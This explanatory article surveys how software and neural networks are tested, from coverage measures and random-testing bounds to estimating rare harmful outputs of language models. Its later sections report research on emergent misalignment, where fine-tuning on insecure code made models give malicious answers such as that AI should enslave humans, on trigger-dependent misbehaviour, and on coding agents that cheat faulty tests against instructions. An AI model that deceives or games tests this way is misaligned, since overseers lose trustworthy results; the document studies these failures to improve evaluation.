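The main experiment was designed to separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still got right. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

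Adding the errors raised coverage by almost the same amount as adding the harmless changes. In models of Llama's type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and 21.6 points with the harmless changes. Across all measures and model types, the errors added only about 0.3 points more. Earlier experiments that reported higher coverage after adding adversarial examples, but did not make this comparison, may have measured little more than the effect of adding inputs.

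The difference was clearer than average in models of Llama's type, where neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the errors and 1.9 points with the harmless changes. At lower thresholds, most units were already active before any text was added, so neither could raise coverage much.

Ren and colleagues also repeated the comparison between varied inputs and many altered copies of a few, and their results nearly reverse those of Yuan and colleagues. In classification tasks, NLC and its order-dependent version put the suites in the expected order in only 3 of 6 cases, while the other measures did so in 23 of 27. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues counted only what each suite added to the coverage of the training data, while Ren and colleagues counted everything the suite covered. It is hard to call any of these measures a reliable guide to diversity when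 different ones did better in two similar experiments.

In practice, adding the 5,000 errors lowered NLC for all three models in the published classification results, whichever attack had produced the errors. In a final experiment, using coverage to guide the generation of new texts increased the number of errors found by less than 5%.

### Different reasons for similar results

Researchers have repeatedly found that coverage is a weak guide to quality in both software and neural networks. Suite size partly explains this in both. Inozemtseva and Holmes had to adjust for it, while most of the network experiments kept it fixed. Every suite in the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues had 100 images, and Dong and colleagues used the same test set for every network that performed a given task. When size did vary, as with the noisy copies of 100 images, most of the older measures were higher for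 larger suites.

Beyond that, the causes are different. Code coverage measures only the first step in exposing a fault, but that step is necessary, whereas activating a unit may not be. In the four-unit network, the fault is in A and B, which turn negative numbers into 0. It affects the answer only when A or B is inactive, so a measure that counts active units gives no credit for the inputs that expose it. In a large network, it may be impossible to identify the faulty units.

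The two bodies of research also measure different outcomes. Field studies of software counted defects that people later reported or fixed. The network experiments mostly counted adversarial examples, which are inputs an algorithm has altered to cause errors, and none of them compared coverage with failures in deployed networks. Kim and colleagues note that researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real neural network faults for comparing the measures. The network experiments therefore do not confirm the field studies, even though their conclusions sound similar.

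The difference also affects what testers can do about a weak correlation. Software teams can probably make coverage more meaningful by strengthening their checks, as the results of Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Stricter checks would do little for image classifiers, because their tests already compare the network's final answer with the right one, and the activation of a unit is only weakly linked to the error.

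## What theory says a finite test suite can show

Every coverage measure described so far sorts a system's possible inputs into classes and counts the classes that tests reach. Statement coverage puts two inputs in the same class if they run the same statement, and neuron coverage does so if they activate the same unit. Counting classes makes sense only if the inputs in a class behave alike, so that one test can stand for all of them.

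Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. In the averaging function from the first section, [2, 4] and the empty list run the same statement, but only the empty list makes it crash, so the class of inputs that run that statement is not homogeneous. If a program passes tests that cover every class and then fails in use, at least one class was not homogeneous.

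Narrower classes help, but testers cannot count on making them homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. Suppose a tester groups the inputs by both the type the program prints and the type it should print. Every class is then homogeneous, and one test from each would show whether the program is correct. But the tester doesn't know whether any inputs make the program print "equilateral" when the right answer is "isosceles". Showing that this class is empty requires a proof, which would make the tests unnecessary.

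### Dividing inputs or sampling at random

Since real classes are mixed, theorists have asked how much it helps to divide the inputs at all. They compare partition testing, which takes a set number of tests from each class, with random testing, which ignores the classes. If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead takes n₁ tests from a class with failure rate θ₁, n₂ from a class with failure rate θ₂, and so on up to class k, the probability is

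1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ.

Suppose a program has 1,000 equally likely inputs and fails on 10 of them, and a tester can afford ten tests. The result depends on how the classes happen to fall around the failures:

| How the tester chooses ten tests | Where the 10 failing inputs are | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all inputs | Anywhere | 9.6% |
| One from each of ten equal classes | One in each class | 9.6% |
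| One from each of ten equal classes | All in one class | 10.0% |
| One from each of nine classes of 10 inputs and one class of 910 | Filling one small class | 100% |
| One from each of nine classes of 10 inputs and one class of 910 | All in the large class | 1.1% |

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) was the first paper to compare partition testing with random testing using a formal model. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) summarises the results. Partition testing does well when it concentrates the failing inputs in a class of their own. When it leaves them in a large class with few tests, it can be many times worse than random testing. It is never worse if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests.

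Later work extended this guarantee to classes of different sizes, provided that each class gets tests in proportion to its size. No other rule for dividing tests among classes guarantees a result at least as good as random testing wherever the failures are. The gain over random testing is usually modest. In programs with planted errors, a version of the method with equal-sized classes gave an improvement of about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

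Hamlet and Taylor had expected partition testing to have a larger advantage over random testing, and tried many variations to find one. In their simplest model, where a random input is equally likely to fall in any class, random testing is at worst about 63% as effective as partition testing. The worst case occurs, for instance, when a program fails on one input in 1,000 and those inputs make up exactly one of 1,000 equal classes. One test per class is certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests find one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In a more realistic model by Duran and Ntafos, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 tests spread over 25 classes.

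Making the classes more homogeneous hardly changed these results. Partition testing was clearly better only when it put more tests where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, or that someone changed late in the design. Ordinary coverage measures give such code no extra weight.

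Gutjahr (1999) argued that these comparisons favour random testing because they treat the failure rate of each class as known. With k classes and uncertain rates, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a fault. Suppose one of ten classes contains nearly all the inputs, and each class independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input. Ten random tests will probably all land in the large class, so they find a fault about 1% of the time. One test per class finds a fault 9.6% of the time.

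Most of the extra faults in this example are in classes that users seldom reach. Finding such a fault could matter a great deal if it could cause a disaster, and Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures. But testers who find none learn little about how often the program will fail in ordinary use. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million successful random tests. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chose the classes.

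### Counting the classes in a neural network

The most direct way to make classes homogeneous is to make them very small, but this quickly becomes impossible for neural networks. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, has 784 brightness values, each from 0 to 1. Testing within 0.1 of every possible brightness takes five values per pixel (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Covering every possible image this closely takes 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, classes with one test each. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷.

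Classes based on the network's internal activity are also numerous. If each of n units is either on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 units, while neuron coverage counts only n items.

The patterns matter because all inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear formula in a network whose units replace negative totals with zero. In the four-unit network from the previous section, which should return the larger of two numbers, the formula is x₁ when A, B and C are on. When only A and C are on, it is x₁ − x₂/2, which is wrong if x₂ is negative. The two tests that gave this network 100% neuron coverage reached only two of its eight possible patterns, and the fault appears in five of the other six.

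The network can be right on some inputs and wrong on others even when they produce the same pattern. Given the inputs 3 and 0, only A and C turn on, and the network correctly returns 3. Given 3 and −2, the same two units turn on, but the network returns the wrong answer.

Ordinary code also has far more combinations than the individual items coverage counts. A program with n independent yes-or-no branches has up to 2ⁿ paths, but branch coverage counts only 2n outcomes. Neural networks share this problem, but they differ from ordinary code in how separate their parts are. Programmers can often keep branches separate enough to test one at a time, whereas training does not require a network's units to work separately.

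### Near neighbours with different answers

A tester who cannot try every input might still hope that a network treats similar inputs alike. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual formal version of this hope. A network f is robust around an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance δ of x.

This is the same-class assumption applied to the neighbourhood of one input, but it requires only that the answers agree, whether or not they are correct. Adversarial examples show that it is often false.

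Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a single unit. Suppose the unit receives all 784 pixels, with weights of either 0.1 or −0.1. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1 raises the unit's total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. Random tests around an image could therefore all pass even though a deliberate change of the same size per pixel causes a failure.

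If the original image is at the centre of one of the 10⁵⁴⁸ cells, all of these changed images are in that cell, so even a test in every cell would not rule out errors between the tests. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes verification methods that can sometimes prove that no change within a given range alters a network's answer. Such a proof justifies the same-class assumption only for the neighbourhood it covers.

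Conventional software does not behave continuously either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than excessive stress. An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry ten tonnes can infer that it will carry five, but a program that works for a list of ten items might still fail for a list of five.

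Adversarial examples prove that a learned system can give different answers to nearly identical inputs. They don't show how often this happens in normal use, because an algorithm searched for them. Byun and colleagues note that nobody knows whether resistance to such attacks is associated with good performance when there is no attacker.

Even ordinary rewording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording that gave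 the highest estimate. Any natural classification by topic or intent would put both versions in the same class.

### The smaller space of realistic inputs

Nearly all of the 10⁵⁴⁸ cells contain meaningless noise. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and shape, so a tester might need to cover only a much smaller space. Byun and colleagues base a coverage measure on this idea. They train a separate model, called an encoder, to summarise each image in d numbers, and divide the range of each number into k sections. Each section contains an equal share of a reference set, such as the training data. Coverage is then

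cells reached by the tests / kᵈ.

Two numbers with ten sections each give 100 cells, and a modest test suite could reach them all. The measure does not depend on the network under test, so it stays the same when developers retrain the network. In experiments on nine networks that recognised digits, classified photographs or steered a car, test suites built with this measure resembled the expected mix of inputs more closely than those built with neuron-based measures, with little loss in their ability to find failures. The results for all the measures varied greatly with the data, the network and the settings.

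The smaller space makes coverage practical, but the number of cells still grows quickly, reaching ten billion with ten numbers instead of two. Many of these cells may contain no realistic image, because dividing each number evenly does not make every combination possible.

Activation patterns are also still too numerous to test. One layer of n units that receives d numbers can have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

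patterns, ignoring inputs exactly on a dividing line, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For 100 units and only ten numbers, this is about 19 trillion. The limit applies if the realistic images lie on a flat ten-dimensional surface, and a curved one could cross more patterns.

More seriously, the encoder groups images by a similarity it learned in its own training, which may not match how the network under test treats them. The network can therefore give different answers for two images in the same cell. The encoder also learns what is realistic from existing data. If a camera records a kind of weather missing from those data, the encoder will place the new images among the old ones, and the coverage figure may not change. The reply is therefore right about how many inputs matter, but it doesn't restore the assumption that one test can represent its class.

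### Combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of classes in a different way. Testers describe the inputs by factors, such as weather, lighting and road type, and cover every combination of values for each small group of factors, rather than for all the factors together. Twelve factors with 10 values each have 10¹² complete combinations but only 6,600 pairs of values, because there are 66 pairs of factors and each has 100 combinations. Each test covers 66 of these pairs of values, so a suite needs at least 100 tests, and in practice somewhat more.

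The method works well if most failures depend on only one or two factors. A suite of 100 tests can include at most a tenth of the 1,000 value combinations for any three factors, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs only on wet mountain roads at dusk. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and elsewhere examined reports of software failures and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them and that hardly any needed more than six.

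This finding makes sense for code, since programmers usually write conditions that involve only a few variables. A neural network combines many inputs at every step. Suppose the 784-pixel unit described above is 1 short of the total at which its answer changes. Changing any two pixels by 0.1 can raise the total by only 0.02. With changes of that size, an attacker must alter at least 100 pixels together, so this failure depends on 100 factors if each pixel counts as one.

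Factors that people choose, such as weather and lighting, might be a better match for the software evidence, but there seems to be no comparable count of how many such factors failures in learned systems involve. Testers would also have to choose the right factors in advance. The rewording experiment suggests this is hard for language, because the probability of a harmful answer rose by several orders of magnitude even though the topic and purpose of the request stayed the same.

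### What random tests can show

A tester can avoid assumptions about classes altogether by estimating how often the system fails. The tests must then be random draws from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. If the failure rate is θ, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

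(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 95% confidence, n tests without a failure therefore show that the rate is no higher than about 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
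| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. The bound does not depend on how many possible inputs, units or activation patterns the system has, which is a great advantage over coverage for a neural network. Estimates of how many miles an automated car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety use the same reasoning.

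A tester can combine coverage with random testing by drawing tests at random from each class in proportion to its share of actual use, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate still holds. In most test suites, however, testers choose many inputs because they are unusual or difficult, so the proportion of tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

The bound also depends on the oracle. If the oracle detects only half of the failures, 3,000 clean tests limit the detected failures to 0.1% of uses, but the true rate could be 0.2%. Running millions of tests therefore requires a fast and reliable automatic check, which is difficult to build when the output is long text.

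Finding the right operational profile can be harder still. Chen, Tse and Yu list several reasons: a new product has no record of use, different users need different things, and their habits change. A small change in use can greatly increase the failure rate. A system might never fail on ordinary requests but fail on 5% of requests of a certain kind. If those requests make up 1% of use, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and 3,000 random tests would have a 22% chance of finding no failure. If their share rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, five times the bound that the clean tests seemed to establish. An attacker who learns which requests cause failures can push the rate much higher.

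### Very low failure rates

Even with a perfect operational profile, testing could not show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. Civil aviation commonly requires a rate below 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds. A critical system with that failure rate, installed on 1,000 aircraft for 30 years, would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

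Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testing would take for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

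They also considered whether a program's rate of improvement during debugging could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, removing six faults reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much with real-time systems, which typically process many inputs a second and use most of the available computing power.

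Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a system work. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. It would have to run for 10⁹ hours without a failure to have an even chance of surviving another 10⁹.

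Other evidence could justify more confidence, such as a good record for the method that produced the system. But after ten successes in ten attempts, the same approach gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the method will succeed again, and it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Someone who needs an even chance that the system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must almost believe it is that reliable before testing starts.

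In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by this message but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheaper computing had made long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt was about whether the simulation and the oracle were right. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

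These arguments do not rule out useful statistical claims about learned systems. Supporting an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible for many of these systems. Testing becomes harder when failures are severe or use is very heavy. For a language model that answers a billion requests a day, supporting a bound of one failure a day would take about three billion clean tests, and developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model.

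### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Recent methods try to get more information from each test than a pass or fail. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

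Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a small set of requests and use the highest values to forecast what a much larger set will contain. The method assumes that the highest values follow a pattern common in the study of extremes. With p as the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches, it expects a straight line between

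log n and −log(−log p).

In practice, each tenfold increase in n should multiply −log p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at the same rate:

| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
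| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |

In this example, a test suite of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly find no failure. But the forecast is that a million requests will probably include one that triggers a failure about three times in 1,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitting the line to the ten highest values in each small set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the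 values were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key term, such as the name of an ingredient, and also produced accurate forecasts.

This is consistent with the 3/n bound. The method supports stronger claims from fewer tests because it assumes that the measured trend continues, which the tests cannot confirm for the range that matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the original, while a widely used model receives billions of requests a day. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real users may ask different things and attackers can adapt their requests to the model's answers.

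Measuring very small elicitation probabilities is expensive in itself. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collect answers from that version, and give each harmful answer x a weight of

(probability of x from the original model) / (probability of x from the unsafe version).

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it half the time. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average weight over all 500 answers is then about 0.0001, the original's true rate. Five hundred answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful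 answer.

In their experiments, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also used the results for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest probability among the other 70%, with good accuracy. That test was easier than forecasting for new users, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. When harmful answers are very rare, even a good judge can distort the estimate. If a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, ordinary sampling will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

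The unsafe version must also produce every important kind of failure that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if it doesn't. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000, and the unsafe version almost never gives the second. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version will probably contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the mistake.

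Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful. They use signals inside the model to choose these answers, and the method saves much work only if those signals are informative.

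Searching for inputs that cause failures has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and reports that, for the rarest, these searches often find no input that produces the output and return an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

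## Failures that do not sit in one part of a model

Estimating a failure rate requires no knowledge of how a system works inside, but code coverage counts parts, which is informative only if faults belong to particular parts. In a conventional program they usually do. If the averaging function from the first section divides by 2 instead of by the length of the list, the fault is in one expression. A test that never runs that expression cannot detect the fault, and a programmer can correct it without changing the rest of the program.

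In a trained network, most inputs pass through the same weights, and training on one kind of example changes weights that are also used to answer others. Some large language models, called mixture-of-experts models, are partial exceptions. In these models, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of the many blocks of units in a layer, and the other blocks do nothing for that token. A block that no test reached would be much like a line of code that never ran. But each block handles many kinds of text, so a single test that reaches it shows little about whether it handles other text correctly.

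### One repair and two new errors

The four-unit network from the section on neuron coverage is small enough to show how shared weights affect a repair. It should return the larger of two numbers. Units A and B output the two numbers, and units C and D output the differences between them, one in each order. All four units replace negative values with 0. Each unit has an output weight of 0.5, and for 3 and −2 the network returns 4 instead of 3.

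Suppose a developer retrains the four output weights on this failure alone. Training changes each weight in proportion to its unit's activation, which is 3 for A, 5 for C and 0 for B and D. The answer becomes correct once A's weight has fallen to 0.41 and C's to 0.35. But A and C also contribute to answers that were right before:

| Inputs | Right answer | Original network | Retrained on 3 and −2 | Output weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1 |
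|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.44 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.91 | 2 |
| −2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Developers normally keep old examples in the training data to prevent this. The weights in the last column satisfy the first three tests and are right for every pair of positive numbers, but they make the answer for −2 and 3 worse. No choice of output weights works for every pair, so a full repair has to change what A and B compute. A should output x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive, B should output −(x₁ + x₂) when the sum is negative, and B's output weight should become −0.5.

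An average score can hide such exchanges. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and its successor gets 920 of the same cases right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the update would fix about 92 cases and break about 72. Real versions share many errors, so both numbers are usually smaller, but they can't be worked out from the gain of 20 alone. In a 2021 paper on image classifiers, Sijie Yan and colleagues called the newly broken cases negative flips and treated avoiding them as a separate goal from reducing total errors. The networks that Yang and colleagues retrained on attack images had the same problem.

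Further training can make a language model's answers worse across many questions even as its test scores rise. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with public weights, which means they trained each one further on a small set of new examples. They repeated this separately for 13 datasets, most of them collections of bad advice or wrong answers. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the average score on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions rose by 1 percentage point, while the share of its answers to other questions that made sense fell by 26.5 points. A team that watched only the three tests would have seen an improvement. The datasets were chosen for their bad effects, so a typical update should do less damage.

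Programmers also break working features, so they rerun old tests after each change. They can often narrow the search for what broke, because a change to the averaging function can affect only code that uses its results. The effects of changing a shared weight are not limited in a comparable way.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The original network and the one in the last column of the table both give the right answer for every pair of positive numbers, so a tester who tried only positive numbers could not tell them apart. For −2 and 3, however, one returns 4 and the other 5. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally good networks training will produce. The researchers trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. These scored almost equally on ordinary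 test data, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted images.

Two versions of a program can also pass the same tests and behave differently on other inputs. A programmer can compare the two versions' source code to see which cases they treat differently, but comparing the weights of two learned models seldom shows this.

Domingues and colleagues provide newer evidence from language models, though it concerns a looser version of the problem. Researchers often summarise a model's misalignment, its tendency to act against its developers' intentions, as the share of malicious answers to eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues compared this rate with a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). They measured how far fine-tuning changed each behaviour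 with

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. A model whose rate of deception rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would score 0.5.

Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the standard questions. Half of these pairs differed by at least 0.28 on some behaviour, about four times the difference expected from chance in the choice of items. Averaged over the eight original models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of wrong mathematical answers also gave a rate of 0.00, but raised deception by 0.31.

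The eight questions were still a good guide to the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. The models in each pair also differed in their starting weights or training data, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their experiment cannot show how much of the variation comes from chance in training. It does show that models with equal scores on a small test can behave very differently.

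### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model to write code differently can also change its answers on unrelated subjects, which a programmer would not expect of an ordinary program. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* and call it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers after fine-tuning was about 50%.

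Betley and colleagues ran controls that help rule out simple explanations. Training on secure code did not make models broadly misaligned, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the requests asked for it explicitly, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, and not just their content. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned.

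Training data can make a model misaligned even when it contains nothing a reviewer would recognise as harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

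Test results also depend on the format of the questions. When Betley and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code to answer in a code format, it gave misaligned answers more often, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give them too. Fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when a particular trigger is present, so tests without the trigger will miss the problem.

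Later studies agree that the effect exists but not on how large or stable it is. Domingues and colleagues found that the average change across behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little partly because the fine-tuning method left a large part of its unusual design untouched. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have come from lower competence.

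*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data had large effects. A few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, could not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in a model with 14 billion weights. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Nadaf also notes that the original rate of 20% came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. A tester can therefore rely on the finding that narrow training sometimes has broad effects, but not on any particular rate.

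### A location without a repair

Emergent misalignment does leave traces inside a model. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter model that represents a piece of text at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the numbers changed. In each of four subjects, including code and sports, four directions, or patterns of simultaneous change across the whole list, captured the main changes. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

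Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions cause the behaviour in this model, though Nadaf tested only one model.

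Other researchers have found similar regularities. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) by their link to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model.

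In software, finding a fault is usually most of the work of repairing it, but Nadaf's attempts to repair the model failed. Three methods of editing the weights after training left the misalignment in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the pattern re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared. Removing the directions during training worked, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

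Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. If a tester asked for the information and got no answer, the test would pass in either case.

Emergent misalignment is non-local in a limited sense. Researchers can trace much of it to a few directions in the model's internal state, but each direction can involve every number in that state, and they have not found a clean way to remove it. Counting active units would not distinguish a misaligned model from an aligned one, because the same units can be active whichever direction their combined activity points in.

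### Failures that arise between agents

Even complete knowledge of one model would not cover failures that arise when several work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied language models working as agents, which can read files, write code and run tests. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, stop and report the problem, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

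When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round this file was empty, but 33% still cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members given an empty file without the sentence.

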